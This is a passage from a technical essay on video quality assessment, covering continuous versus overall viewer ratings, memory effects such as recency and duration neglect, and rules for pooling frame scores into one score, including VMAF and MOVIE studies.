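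The method only works if viewers can keep up with changes in quality. *Continuous Assessment of Image Quality* tested this by comparing slider ratings of a video with separate ratings of very short fragments of it, each played forwards and backwards. It concluded that viewers can follow changes almost instantaneously, because the two sets of ratings agreed well enough. Pinson and Wolf's viewers were slower when quality improved, and seemed to need 6 to 8 seconds to move the slider to the right place after a jump from a poor scene to a clean one.

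Because viewers react at different speeds, brief faults also look smaller in the average curve. Suppose every viewer lowers the slider by 2 points for one second, but at most a third of them have it down at the same time. The average then never falls by more than about 0.7 points. The ITU cautions that varying delays may influence the results, and the 2023 edition still describes the size of this effect as under study.

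To test how faithfully a system reproduces a video, ITU adds a two-picture version called simultaneous double stimulus for continuous evaluation (SDSCE). The original and the processed video play at the same time, side by side or on two aligned screens. Viewers know which is the original and move a slider between 0 and 100 to show how closely the processed video matches it. The method was first proposed to test how well very low bitrate video withstands transmission errors. Pinson and Wolf object that viewers must keep shifting their attention between the two pictures. Viewers could presumably miss a short glitch in the processed video while looking at the original.

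Continuous rating has not replaced the short-clip tests. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *Research Related to New Audiovisual Quality Recommendation, 2011* (2011), a review of test methods, describes SSCQE as the fastest method but says it was not popular with testers, perhaps because the results are harder to analyse. A slider is also awkward for someone holding a phone. The ITU's second standard for viewing tests, P.910, *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023), has sections on long clips and on stalls in playback, but continuous rating is not one of its five main methods. The ITU approved a new edition on 29 July 2026.

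ITU's work on AI-generated video is at an earlier stage. In September 2026, China submitted *Study on Subjective Quality Assessment Methods for AI-Generated Video* (2026) to the ITU group responsible for broadcast quality, as an information document. VQEG's *Subjective and objective assessment of GenAI content (SOGAI)* describes a working group that wants to standardise both viewing tests and metrics for generated content. A 2026 ITU draft covers metrics for AI-enhanced video, which is a different problem because enhancement starts from an existing video. A generated video has no original, so testers can't use DSIS, DSCQS or SDSCE in their usual form. They can still ask viewers to rate the video by itself, move a slider as they watch, or compare it with another generated video.

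### How moments become a verdict

The simplest way to test how memory affects ratings is to move the same fault from the beginning of a clip to the end. Aldridge and colleagues used DSCQS with clips of 10 and 30 seconds, compressed with MPEG-2 at 1 to 7.5 megabits per second. In the 30-second clips, viewers gave significantly more weight to faults near the end. A fault in the last 10 seconds typically lowered the rating by about half a point more, on a 5-point scale, than an identical fault in the first 10. The researchers think this recency effect probably comes from the short span of working memory.

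Half a point is more than the margin of about 0.4 points worked out earlier for a panel of 15, so the position of a fault could decide which of two encoders comes out ahead. The half point is a difference between ratings, but Mercer Moss and colleagues summarise the finding as viewers weighting the last 10 seconds 10% more than the first 10. If the fault lowers quality by 2 points while it lasts, and the verdict is a weighted average of the three 10-second parts, the last part's share of the total weight would have to be 25 percentage points larger than the first part's to produce that difference.

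*Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television picture quality* (Hands and Avons, 2001) reports five experiments on brief faults in digital television. A 30-second clip got lower ratings when its worst part came at the end, but this effect disappeared when viewers rated the picture continuously. How long a fault lasted made little difference to the ratings, a pattern psychologists call duration neglect. The best predictor of the ratings was how bad the picture got at its worst.

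Duration neglect is a problem for any metric that averages over time. In the earlier 300-frame example, ninety broken frames instead of nine would lower the average frame score from 0.876 to 0.66, but the worst score would still be 0.1. Viewers who reacted only to the worst moment would rate the two clips equally. But this can't be the whole explanation, because such viewers would also ignore when that moment occurred, and Hands and Avons found that its position mattered.

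Hamberg and de Ridder (1999), in *Time-varying Image Quality*, combined both tendencies in one model. Their viewers rated a 3-minute MPEG-2 video continuously and also gave overall ratings to segments of 10, 30, 60 and 180 seconds. The model gives more weight to recent moments and to severe faults. Let $d(t)$ be the impairment at time $t$, meaning how far the momentary rating is below the top of the scale, and let the segment last $T$ seconds. One way to write the model is

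$$D = \left(\frac{\int_0^T e^{-(T-t)/\tau}\, d(t)^p\, dt}{\int_0^T e^{-(T-t)/\tau}\, dt}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $D$ is the overall impairment. The best fit had a decay time $\tau$ of 26 seconds and a power $p$ of 3. With that decay time, a moment 18 seconds before the end has half the weight of the final moment, and one a minute before the end has a tenth. Cubing the impairment makes a 3-point fault count 27 times as much as a 1-point fault of the same length and position. Taking the cube root afterwards returns the result to the original scale.

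Applying this formula to a 30-second clip shows how the parts interact. The clip is perfect except for one fault 3 points deep.

| Fault | Overall impairment by the formula | Plain average |
|---|---:|---:|
| First 10 seconds | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| Last 10 seconds | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| Last 2 seconds | 1.43 | 0.20 |

Moving the 10-second fault from the start to the end lowers the score by 0.53 points, close to the half point that Aldridge and colleagues found, though the agreement is rough because the result depends on the assumed depth of the fault. Making the final fault five times as long multiplies the plain average by 5 but the formula's result by only about 1.6, so the formula reduces the influence of duration without removing it. A higher power would reduce it further, and as the power increased without limit, only the worst moment would count.

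For a 10-second clip, the weights vary much less, from 0.68 at the beginning to 1 at the end. This fits ITU's statement that memory has no significant effect on DSCQS ratings of 10-second excerpts. It also fits later findings that a plain mean of frame scores is usually good enough for clips of 8 to 10 seconds. ITU lists exponential weighting as a possible way to turn a slider record into a single rating, still under study.

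### Streaming and stalls

In streaming, the picture can also freeze, or stall. In *Study of Temporal Effects on Subjective Video Quality of Experience*, Bampis, Li and colleagues (2017) showed 56 people videos of at least a minute on a phone, with sound. For each of 14 scenes, they made seven versions showing different ways a player could handle a connection that drops from 250 to 100 kilobits per second for about 22 seconds. Some versions kept playing at a lower bitrate, some stalled, and some did both. An eighth version played at a steady 500 kilobits per second, which brought the total to 112 videos. Viewers rated quality with an on-screen slider while they watched, then gave each video an overall rating.

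The overall ratings separated the 500-kilobit version from the rest but often didn't distinguish between the seven ways of coping with a slower connection. Averages of the slider ratings distinguished more of them. For example, versions with two stalls of almost 7 seconds, or one of more than 8 seconds followed by a low bitrate, scored lower than the versions in which the player had some video stored when the connection slowed. Bampis and colleagues attribute this difference between the overall and slider ratings to recency and duration neglect. By the time viewers gave their overall rating, they had watched at least another 15 to 20 seconds at 250 kilobits per second.

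The way the researchers averaged the slider ratings may account for part of this difference. For five of the seven versions, they averaged only the ratings from the point where the connection slowed. For the other two, which used a lower bitrate from the start, they averaged the whole video. In the five versions, the damaged part therefore counts for more, and the slider averages cover less of the video than the overall ratings do.

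Bampis and colleagues also compared the overall rating with the average slider rating in each 10-second window. The rank correlation was highest for windows near the end, fell for windows up to about 45 seconds back, and rose again for windows before that. When a video stalled twice, the correlation was much lower even for the most recent windows. The researchers suggest that viewers mostly rely on recent moments if quality is steady, but can still remember an unpleasant event that happened early. The tendency to remember the beginning of a series is called the primacy effect.

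This is weaker evidence for recency than the experiments with 30-second clips, because the researchers did not test the same fault at both the beginning and the end of a video. Viewers also used the same type of bar for their ratings during the video and their overall rating, so someone who had just set the slider to 3 may have been inclined to give an overall 3. The slider ratings themselves did clearly depend on what came before, since they fell sharply when the video stalled and recovered more slowly when it resumed, a lag known as hysteresis.

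### Why the estimates of memory differ

Pinson and Wolf concluded that viewers who used a slider to rate how good the picture looked at each moment drew on at most the last 9 to 15 seconds of video. In Hamberg and de Ridder's model of overall ratings, which cover a whole segment, a moment 15 seconds before the end still has 56% of the final moment's weight. Both findings can be true, because a viewer can move the slider back up after a stall and still hold the stall against the video when judging all of it.

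Pinson and Wolf took clips of 8 or 9 seconds from six earlier experiments and had 20 people rate them continuously, in two different orders. They had three reasons for their estimate:

- The slider's position at the end of a clip agreed well with earlier ratings of the same clip, with an overall correlation of 0.94. In most of those experiments, people had seen only the short clip and its original before voting, so if older video had strongly influenced the slider, the match should have been worse.
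- For 20 clips, they could compare two separate slider experiments. The ratings agreed poorly 1 to 3 seconds into a clip but reached a stable correlation of at least 0.92 after about 7 seconds. By then, whatever viewers had seen before the clip apparently no longer mattered much.
- They predicted one group's ratings from those of the other group, which had seen the clips in a different order. Knowing how the groups' ratings had differed earlier improved the prediction only if the difference was less than about 14 seconds old.

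The clips in the new experiment changed every 8 or 9 seconds, and Pinson and Wolf acknowledge that viewers may have taken each cut as a cue to start their judgment afresh. They therefore repeated the third analysis on a continuous one-minute scene of dancers and again found little influence beyond about 15 seconds. The instructions may also have shortened the estimate, because they encouraged viewers to respond to rapid changes. ITU is more cautious with SDSCE, where testers discard the first 100 seconds of votes on each new video so that the previous one doesn't affect the result.

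Clip length also limits what a study can find. An experiment with 30-second clips can't reveal a memory effect that lasts two minutes. Hamberg and de Ridder used longer segments, but all of them came from one 3-minute video, so their 26-second figure may partly reflect where the worst scenes were in that video. Longer clips can make viewers more lenient. Mercer Moss and colleagues cite an experiment in which clips of 1 to 4 minutes got higher ratings than clips of 10 to 30 seconds. The proposed explanation was that people become absorbed in the content and pay less attention to the picture.

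Hands and Avons found no recency effect when viewers rated continuously, but Bampis and colleagues' viewers also rated continuously, and their overall ratings still followed the most recent moments. Bampis and colleagues used videos that were at least twice as long and often contained stalls, which may have made it harder to keep the whole video in mind. Alternatively, the correlation they found may have come from something other than memory, such as the shared rating bar.

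### Which rating a metric should predict

A metric that perfectly predicted overall ratings would also reproduce the effects of memory on them. In Hamberg and de Ridder's model, a 3-point fault gives an overall impairment of 2.26 if it fills the first 17 seconds of a 30-second clip, and 2.33 if it fills the last 10. The model therefore predicts that viewers will rate the first clip slightly better, even though its damage lasts 7 seconds longer. An engineer who tuned an encoder to such a metric could improve the encoder's score by moving damage to the beginning of a clip, even if the damage then lasted longer.

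Hands and Avons' result suggests that the recency effect comes largely from how people recall a clip, rather than from a settled preference. The effect disappeared when people rated continuously, but it should have persisted if they minded late faults more. Giving the end more weight would be reasonable if viewers did care more about it. A blocky picture during the winning goal, for example, might spoil a match more than one during the warm-up. And a service that wants to know what people will say about a programme afterwards has to predict their remembered impression, whatever shaped it.

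The case against giving severe faults heavy weight is weaker. A few seconds of unrecognisable picture may do more harm than a long stretch of slight blur, because viewers lose track of what is happening. The experiments don't show how much of this weight reflects real annoyance and how much reflects poor memory for how long the milder faults lasted.

The moment-by-moment record avoids some of these problems. It shows where quality fell and for how long, which an engineer needs to know to fix the fault, but it is noisier. Bampis and colleagues found that some viewers ignored one stall and then penalized the next one severely, and the researchers had to discard ratings that differed greatly from everyone else's. Researchers also have to choose how to summarize the record. A plain average of the slider readings assumes that every second matters equally, which is as much a choice as giving the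 end more weight.

When events happen in the wrong order, the slider also shows when viewers noticed the fault rather than when it began. If a cup breaks early in a video and is whole again 40 seconds later, the rating can fall only when the whole cup reappears. A 10-second clip from either part would look fine, so the rating would have to cover both moments. Sliders have been found to reflect only about the last 15 seconds of picture quality, but we can't infer from this how long viewers remember a broken cup.

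Moment-by-moment ratings are better for comparing encoders or locating faults, provided that testers allow for reaction times. Overall ratings are better for predicting how satisfied people will say they were. The preference labels used to train reward models are also overall judgments if people choose after watching both clips, so they may have the same bias towards endings and worst moments. The bias towards endings is probably small for clips of 10 seconds or less.

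Some quality models provide both kinds of score. One ITU model, described by GlobalSpec, predicts an overall MOS for 5 to 10 seconds of video and a score for each second. Another model can combine the per-second scores for sessions of 1 to 5 minutes. Researchers who want to collect both kinds from viewers should preferably use a separate group for each. If continuous rating removes the recency effect, as it did for Hands and Avons, people who have just spent a minute moving a slider may give a different overall rating from people who only watched.

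## Temporal pooling: turning frame scores into one number

The nine broken frames barely lowered the average score of the 300-frame clip described earlier. A different pooling rule would have given them more weight. Choosing a rule means guessing how viewers combine good and bad moments.

Two example clips, with frames scored from 0 to 100, help compare the rules. The first is ten seconds long and has 300 frames: 270 frames score 90, and the other 30 frames score 30. The second scores 84 on every frame. In the formulas, $q_t$ is the score of frame $t$ and $T$ is the number of frames.

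### Rules that ignore order

The arithmetic mean,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t,$$

is 84 for both clips. Using it makes sense if every moment matters equally to viewers and a short severe fault is no worse than a long mild one. One frame that loses 60 points costs as much as ten frames that lose 6 points each.

The harmonic mean,

$$\frac{T}{\sum_{t} 1/q_t},$$

gives low scores more influence because their reciprocals are large. For the first clip it is 300/(3 + 1) = 75. This fits viewers who mind a fall from 40 to 30 more than a fall from 90 to 80. The rule becomes erratic near zero. If 299 frames score 90 and a single frame scores 1, the harmonic mean is 69.

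Taking the minimum gives 30, which would be right if viewers judged a video only by its worst frame. Streaming Learning Center's *Best Practices for Netflix's VMAF Metric* describes a video whose score plunged for a single frame, and most viewers wouldn't have noticed. The minimum would give the entire video that frame's score.

Percentile pooling is less extreme. It averages the lowest $k$ percent of the scores,

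$$\frac{1}{|L_k|}\sum_{t \in L_k} q_t,$$

where $L_k$ is the set of those frames. With $k = 5$, it uses the worst 15 frames of the first clip and again gives 30. The result would still be 30 if half the clip were bad, so the rule suits viewers who remember how bad the worst part was but not how long it lasted. That resembles the duration neglect that Hands and Avons found. For faults shorter than $k$ percent of the clip, length does matter. With only nine bad frames the result would be 54.

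Minkowski pooling raises the values to a power $p$ before averaging and takes the $p$-th root afterwards. Applied to each frame's shortfall from 100, it gives

$$100 - \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(100 - q_t)^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and as $p$ grows the result approaches the minimum. With $p = 3$, the shortfalls of 10 and 70 become 1,000 and 343,000. Their average over the clip is 35,200, the cube root of that is 32.8, and the score is about 67. The formula is Hamberg and de Ridder's model of viewers' ratings without the part that gives older moments less weight.

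The power needs to apply to the shortfall. Some researchers apply it to the scores themselves, as $\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t q_t^p\right)^{1/p}$, which gives good frames more weight than bad ones. With $p = 3$, the first clip then gets 87, higher than its mean.

VQPooling sorts the frames into a low-scoring group $G_L$ and a high-scoring group $G_H$ with a clustering algorithm, then gives the high group less weight. In the version that Tu and colleagues tested, the result is

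$$\frac{\sum_{t \in G_L} q_t + w\sum_{t \in G_H} q_t}{|G_L| + w|G_H|}, \qquad w = \left(1 - \frac{M_L}{M_H}\right)^2,$$

where $M_L$ and $M_H$ are the average scores of the two groups. The idea is that the worst parts dominate viewers' judgments, but the good parts still count for something. In the example, $w$ is 4/9 and the clip gets 78.

The formula can lower a clip's score when its bad frames improve, because the good frames then receive less weight. If the 30 bad frames improve from a score of 30 to 60, $w$ falls to 1/9 and the clip's score drops from 78 to 75. This may do little harm when comparing finished videos, but a generator trained on such a score could raise it by making its worst frames worse.

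All these rules are order-blind, meaning that rearranging the frames doesn't change the result. Suppose the 30 bad frames of the first clip form one bad second in the middle. If every tenth frame were bad instead, the clip would pulse three times a second, but all the numbers above would stay the same. Giving recent frames more weight makes the result depend on order, but mainly on how late the bad frames come rather than on how scattered they are.

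### Hysteresis pooling

An experiment with viewers led to a rule that can distinguish these two arrangements. In *Temporal Hysteresis Model of Time Varying Subjective Video Quality*, Seshadrinathan and Bovik (2011) made 150 damaged versions of ten source videos, each about ten seconds long. Some had compression artifacts and others had simulated transmission errors. Thirty-eight viewers rated each video with an on-screen slider while it played, then gave it an overall rating. The analysis used ratings from 32 of the viewers.

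The average of the slider ratings, excluding the first second, predicted the overall rating with a linear correlation of 0.962. Giving later moments more weight made the prediction worse. Seshadrinathan and Bovik think the clips were probably too short for a recency effect, which is consistent with Hamberg and de Ridder's decay time of 26 seconds. The correlation is unlikely to come from viewers leaving the slider where it was, because the software returned it to the centre before the overall rating.

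So the plain mean works well on viewers' own moment-by-moment ratings. It works less well on a metric's scores, because the metric's scores recovered almost at once after a fault, while viewers lowered the slider sharply when quality dropped and raised it only slowly when the picture recovered. In one video with several short drops in quality, the metric's score recovered after each drop, while viewers' ratings sank steadily.

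Seshadrinathan and Bovik therefore kept the mean as the last step but first adjusted the frame scores to behave more like viewers' ratings. The adjusted score has two parts. The memory part is the worst score in the previous two seconds,

$$l_t = \min(q_{t-\tau}, \dots, q_{t-1}),$$

where $\tau$ is the number of frames in two seconds. The current part, $m_t$, covers the next two seconds. It sorts their scores from worst to best and takes a weighted average, with weights that fall off like half a bell curve. At 30 frames per second, the worst ten of the 61 frames receive about two thirds of the weight. The adjusted scores and the final result are

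$$q'_t = 0.8\,m_t + 0.2\,l_t, \qquad S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t q'_t.$$

The memory formula here is Tu and colleagues' version. Seshadrinathan and Bovik give a recursion in which each memory value is the minimum of earlier memory values rather than of earlier frame scores. As printed, the memory value would always equal the first frame's score, which contradicts their description.

The table applies the rules to the first clip, with the bad frames together and then spread out, and to the uniform clip.

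| Pooling rule | One bad second | Every tenth frame bad | Uniform 84 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arithmetic mean | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Harmonic mean | 75 | 75 | 84 |
| Minimum | 30 | 30 | 84 |
| Lowest 5% | 30 | 30 | 84 |
| Minkowski on the shortfall, $p = 3$ | 67 | 67 | 84 |
| VQPooling | 78 | 78 | 84 |
| Hysteresis | about 75 | about 56 | 84 |

When the bad frames are together, about half of the clip is more than two seconds away from them and keeps its full score. When they are spread out, almost every two-second stretch contains six or seven of them, so the adjusted score stays low throughout. The lower score for the pulsing clip is plausible, given how much the viewers in Ni and colleagues' experiment disliked rapid switching.

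Hysteresis pooling sorts the scores within each two-second window, so their order inside the window doesn't affect $m_t$. A clip with three bad frames in a row every second would score almost the same as one with a single bad frame every third of a second. The rule also lowers scores for up to two seconds before a fault, when no viewer can have seen it yet. A bad second at the start of the clip therefore lowers the overall score less than the same second in the middle, to about 83 instead of 75, because there are no earlier frames to mark down.

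Seshadrinathan and Bovik tested the rule on the same 150 videos with PSNR, SSIM and MOVIE, and also reported MOVIE's spatial and temporal components separately. The figures below are rank correlations with viewers' overall ratings.

| Metric | Mean over time | Hysteresis pooling |
|---|---:|---:|
| PSNR | 0.606 | 0.626 |
| SSIM | 0.697 | 0.733 |
| MOVIE, spatial part | 0.727 | 0.801 |
| MOVIE, temporal part | 0.806 | 0.815 |
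| MOVIE | 0.789 | 0.839 |

Every metric improved, and the temporal part of MOVIE improved least. PSNR and SSIM gained more from a new way of combining scores within each frame, based on how much they vary across the picture, than from temporal pooling. Both columns include this change, which alone had raised PSNR from 0.540 to 0.606 and SSIM from 0.526 to 0.697. Seshadrinathan and Bovik chose the two-second window and the weight of 0.8 because these values worked well, apparently on these same videos, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. This is less of a worry because the results varied little for windows of one to three seconds.

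### Tests on videos that people filmed themselves

Tu and colleagues compared twelve pooling rules on new videos that people had filmed and uploaded. They took frame scores from five no-reference metrics for still images. One set had 1,200 eight-second videos from Flickr, and the other had 585 ten-second videos from mobile devices. They repeatedly trained on a random 80% of each set and tested on the rest. Averaging their rank correlations over the five metrics gives the following results for seven of the rules.

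| Pooling rule | Flickr videos | Mobile videos |
|---|---:|---:|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.665 | 0.600 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.656 | 0.609 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.651 | 0.633 |
| VQPooling | 0.666 | 0.623 |
| Hysteresis | 0.673 | 0.625 |
| More weight on recent frames | 0.664 | 0.584 |
| Largest jumps between frame scores | 0.376 | 0.503 |

On the Flickr videos, no rule was significantly better than the mean. On the mobile videos, the rules that give more weight to bad moments gained about 0.03. Tu and colleagues suggest that the mobile videos vary more in quality over time because the camera moves more. They recommend these rules for videos with a lot of motion or uneven quality, and the mean for the rest. They inferred this by comparing two collections that also differ in other ways, and did not test it by sorting the clips by motion.

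The method in the last row of the table uses only the largest 10% of the changes between neighbouring scores and ignores how high the scores are. It predicts ratings much less well than the mean does, so instability is a poor substitute for overall quality. It does better than one might expect on the mobile videos, perhaps because the clips whose scores fluctuate most also tend to be the worst overall.

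The choice of frame metric mattered far more than the choice of pooling rule. With the plain mean, the five metrics ranged from 0.552 to 0.749 on the Flickr videos. Emphasizing bad frames can even erase some of a good metric's advantage, as when Tu and colleagues averaged only the lowest 10% of scores from CORNIA, the strongest metric, and its result fell to 0.696. A low score can come from a bad frame or from an error in the metric, so a rule that uses only the lowest scores also picks up the errors.

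### The VMAF pooling study

VMAF, Netflix's video quality metric, scores every frame and averages the scores by default. Netflix has acknowledged that averaging can hide short stretches of poor quality. Streaming Learning Center's *Netflix Introduces New Quality Metric* gives the example of a video with 90 good minutes and 5 poor ones, which would get a very good average even though viewers would probably remember the poor part. If the good minutes score 90 and the poor ones 30, the mean is 86.8, only about 3 points lower than if every minute had scored 90. Netflix suggested that giving more weight to low scores might be closer to human perception.

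Batsi and Kondi (2020) tested this in *Improved Temporal Pooling for Perceptual Video Quality Assessment Using VMAF*. They concluded that the mean hides bad frames and overestimates quality, and that Minkowski pooling matches viewers' ratings better. The detailed figures are in Batsi's master's thesis in Greek, *Εξάγοντας την αντιληπτή ποιότητα βίντεο από μετρήσεις της μεθόδου VMAF* (2019), which covers part of Netflix's test set and part of a set from the Video Quality Experts Group (VQEG).

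| Pooling rule | Netflix clips | VQEG clips |
|---|---:|---:|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.918 | 0.924 |
| Minkowski on the scores, $p = 8$ | 0.924 | 0.926 |
| Median | 0.912 | 0.930 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.914 | 0.923 |
| Lowest 5% | 0.900 | 0.891 |
| Minimum | 0.901 | 0.875 |

These rank correlations don't support the explanation. Batsi applied the power to the scores rather than to the shortfall, so a power of 8 gives more weight to the good frames, as Batsi notes when introducing the formula. The clip in the example would get 88.8, nearly 5 points above its mean. The rules that do give more weight to bad frames all did worse than the mean. On the VQEG clips, the best rule in the table was the median, which can stay the same however bad almost half the frames are.

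The gains in rank correlation were also tiny, at 0.006 and 0.002, and Batsi picked the power of 8 from more than a dozen candidates using the same clips. The typical prediction error improved more clearly on the Netflix clips, from 11.5 to 10.4 points, though that improvement also depends on the chosen power. These results suggest that the pooling rule made little difference here. The Netflix clips lasted only six seconds and had no transmission errors, so many probably contained no brief, severe fault for the mean to hide. Bampis, Li and colleagues have since announced a new version of the metric in *VMAF v1*, and these results may not apply to it.

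### Longer videos

In *To pool or not to pool*, Seufert, Slanina and colleagues (2013) compared pooling rules on streaming sessions in which the quality changed, using ratings they collected online. They computed the rules from PSNR, SSIM or bitrate, and found that some rules did clearly better than others. According to Bampis and colleagues, the plain mean did best on the long videos, though one might expect it to do worse there because memory ought to matter more in a video that lasts minutes.

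The result is surprising, but it rests on only two pieces of source footage. It may also reflect the design of the competing rules, since two seconds of memory covers a fifth of a ten-second clip but only about 1% of a three-minute one. Most rules will also rank sessions similarly if quality rises and falls many times during each session.

Bampis and colleagues got a different result on their own videos of at least a minute. They tried hysteresis pooling, VQPooling and the average of the lowest 5% of scores. On the videos that never stalled, most of the metrics they tested predicted overall ratings better with one of these rules than with the mean. But ST-RRED, a metric that already compares frames over time, gained almost nothing. NIQE, which scores single frames without a reference, did considerably worse when they used only its lowest scores, probably because some of those scores were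 unreliable.

Another approach for long sessions is to pool in two stages. Pham Ngoc, Hoßfeld and colleagues slide a window along the video and predict the overall rating from the quality of the worst, last, best and average windows. They chose these four by statistically analyzing viewers' ratings. The worst and last windows correspond to the two memory effects from the viewing tests. Because a window smooths out a single faulty frame score, the worst window is safer to use than the worst frame.

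### Pooling in recent metrics

The mean is still common in new metrics, even those that don't score frames separately. *CGVQM+D* (2025) presents a metric for computer graphics that uses a neural network to process several frames at once, then averages the error values over the picture and over time. The paper reports that viewers often rated a whole video by a small local fault, such as ghosting around drifting particles, and that the average failed to reflect this.

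The mean also distorted the metric during fitting. Developers adjust such a metric until its averages match viewers' ratings. If viewers dislike a video because of one small fault, the average can match their low rating only if the metric exaggerates its error values. *CGVQM+D* shows that minor distortions appear too strong in the error maps for this reason. So a poor choice of $P$ can distort $q$ when developers fit the two together.

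Evaluators of generated video have begun to use scoring rules that depend on order. *Orbia* (2026), a test of whether generated videos show a consistent 3D world, divides each video into five-second windows. It combines the average score with a measure of how far later windows fall below the first one. This suits video generators because their output may get worse as a video goes on. A video whose windows score 90, 70 and 50 has the same average as one whose windows score 50, 70 and 90, but only the first loses points for decline.

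Because the measure compares later windows with the first, it penalizes a video that starts badly less for decline, since its quality can't drop much further, although its low average still lowers the score. The order of the windows after the first doesn't matter either, so scores of 90, 50, 90 and 50 give the same result as 90, 90, 50 and 50. The measure can therefore detect lasting decline, but it can't distinguish it from quality that keeps dropping and recovering.

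Researchers at Cambridge are testing such patterns on viewers, using clips made of three parts with different resolutions and frame rates. University of Cambridge's *Temporal Pooling Dashboard (v2)* compares the ratings with an existing metric, ColorVideoVDP. In these preliminary results, viewers penalised a dip in the middle more than the metric did. They were forgiving when a clip started badly and improved, but showed a recency effect when it got worse. An earlier version, University of Cambridge's *Temporal Pooling Dashboard*, covered 150 combinations and included a warning that the values for clips with changing quality were unstable for several scenes.

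### Which failures pooling can repair

Pooling can correct a video's overall score if the frame scores drop when viewers see the fault. For one short burst of broken picture, giving the worst frames more weight is enough. If quality dips repeatedly, the rule must also account for the order of the frames, as hysteresis pooling does. The right amount of extra weight depends on how reliable the lowest frame scores are, which is why the same rule helped some metrics and hurt others.

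Pooling can't detect stalls, because a frozen picture can be perfectly sharp. When Bampis and colleagues included the videos that stalled, the metrics predicted ratings much less well, and better pooling no longer improved the predictions significantly. Models that also received information about the stalls did significantly better. Pooling also can't distinguish the flickering grey wall from the steady one, even with a perfect model of viewers' memory, because their frame scores match. *Perceptual Visual Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey of the field, finds that metrics built by pooling frame scores handle motion and consistency between frames poorly. More advanced methods measure motion and change over time directly, as well as picture quality.

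## Measures that compare frames with one another

The simplest way to compare frames is to subtract each one from the next, but this also counts ordinary movement as a fault. Suppose a row of 100 pixels crosses the edge of a sliding door, with values of 60 on one side and 180 on the other, and the door moves two pixels per frame. Two pixels in the row change by 120 levels each, so the mean squared difference is 288, compared with only 16 for the flickering grey wall. A useful measure has to separate changes caused by movement from other changes.

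### Following the movement

A motion-compensated flicker measure does this in three steps:

1. **Estimate the movement.** For each small block of a frame, a program searches the next frame for the best match. The shift between the two blocks is a motion vector. Optical-flow programs estimate a vector for every pixel.
2. **Warp the frame.** The program moves each pixel along its vector, to where it should be in the next frame.
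3. **Score what remains.** It subtracts the warped frame from the real next frame, leaves out pixels that a moving object has covered or uncovered, and averages the squared differences.

If $r_t(x)$ is the value of pixel $x$ in frame $t$, $v$ is its vector and $N$ is the number of pixels, the result is

$$F_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \big(r_{t+1}(x+v) - r_t(x)\big)^2.$$

With correct motion vectors, the door scores 0 and the wall still scores 16. In *Video quality metric for temporal fluctuation measurement*, Yang and Wu (2010) mention sums of squared differences, with and without motion compensation, as existing measures of this kind.

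The score depends heavily on the vectors. If the door's vector is one pixel too short, one pixel in the row still differs by 120 levels and the score is 144, nine times that of the flickering wall, although nothing is wrong with the video. A wrong vector can also hide a real defect. Block matching assumes that objects keep their brightness, so when a patch suddenly brightens, the program may match it to another patch that was already that bright, and the flicker no longer raises the score.

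An undamaged original helps with the false alarms. The program can apply the same vectors to both videos and subtract the original's change from the processed video's change. With $o_t$ for the original and $e_t = r_t - o_t$ for the error,

$$\big(r_{t+1}(x+v) - r_t(x)\big) - \big(o_{t+1}(x+v) - o_t(x)\big) = e_{t+1}(x+v) - e_t(x).$$

The scene cancels out, so a perfect copy scores 0 even if the motion vectors are wrong. A widely used older measure avoids vectors by examining only I-frame blocks that stay still in the original. It works for a pulsing background but misses flicker on anything that moves.

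The result also depends on whether the motion vectors come from the original or the processed video. In texture floating, the water stays in place on the screen while the camera pans. Vectors estimated from the processed video would correctly show no motion in the water, so the warped frame would match the next one almost perfectly. Vectors from the original follow the pan, so the warped frame would not match the next one.

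Even with perfect vectors, $F_t$ compares only two neighbouring frames, so it can't measure how fast a flicker repeats. The video that cycles between black and white at 60 hertz looks steady grey to viewers, but would get the worst possible score. $F_t$ also understates slow changes. If the grey wall brightens by one level per second for half a minute, it ends up 30 levels too bright, yet the average of $F_t$ at 30 frames per second is only about 0.03. A frozen clip has no differences between frames, so without an original to compare it with, it gets a perfect score.

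### The MOVIE index

MOVIE (MOtion-based Video Integrity Evaluation) uses filters that span several frames. Seshadrinathan and Bovik designed it, and their paper *Motion Tuned Spatio-temporal Quality Assessment of Natural Videos* (2010) criticized existing metrics for making little direct use of motion.

The method relies on a link between movement and frequency. When stripes with $k$ cycles per pixel move at $v$ pixels per second, the brightness at a fixed point on the screen rises and falls $kv$ times per second. Stripes that repeat every 20 pixels and move at 60 pixels per second therefore produce a 3-hertz signal. If compression also makes their contrast swing between positive and negative five times a second, the signal becomes

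$$\cos 2\pi(kx - 3t)\,\cos 2\pi 5t = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2\pi(kx - 8t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2\pi(kx + 2t).$$

This is one set of stripes at 8 hertz and another at 2 hertz moving the opposite way. Neither matches the true speed, so the flicker can be distinguished from the movement. Real flicker is usually weaker and preserves most of the 3-hertz signal, but it adds the same kind of extra components.

MOVIE runs the original and the processed video through a bank of filters, each of which responds to patterns of a certain width, direction and rate of change. The spatial part of the index compares the two videos' responses filter by filter. For the temporal part, MOVIE estimates the movement at each point of the original, gives positive weights to filters that fit this movement and negative weights to the others, and compares the weighted sums for the two videos. Because the weights are based on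 the original's motion, a floating texture should produce a difference. This may not have been enough in practice, since Zeng and colleagues still knew of no reliable metric for floating textures four years later.

Like any full-reference metric, MOVIE needs an original for comparison, so it can't score generated video. Its motion estimates can fail where two movements overlap, as with a reflection in a shop window. A wrong estimate doesn't lower the score of a perfect copy, but it can give the wrong filters the most weight when the video is damaged. The filters also cover only a short stretch of video.

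The original MOVIE does not account for motion silencing, the tendency of movement to hide flicker. After a series of studies with viewers, Choi and Bovik (2016) proposed FS-MOVIE, a version that first predicts how visible the flicker is, in *Flicker Sensitive Motion Tuned Video Quality Assessment*. *Video quality assessment accounting for temporal visual masking of local flicker* (Choi and Bovik, 2018) reports that FS-MOVIE outperformed the most recent metrics they tested on four databases. This supports adjusting the flicker penalty for movement, although the metric's designers made the comparison.

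### ColorVideoVDP's temporal channels

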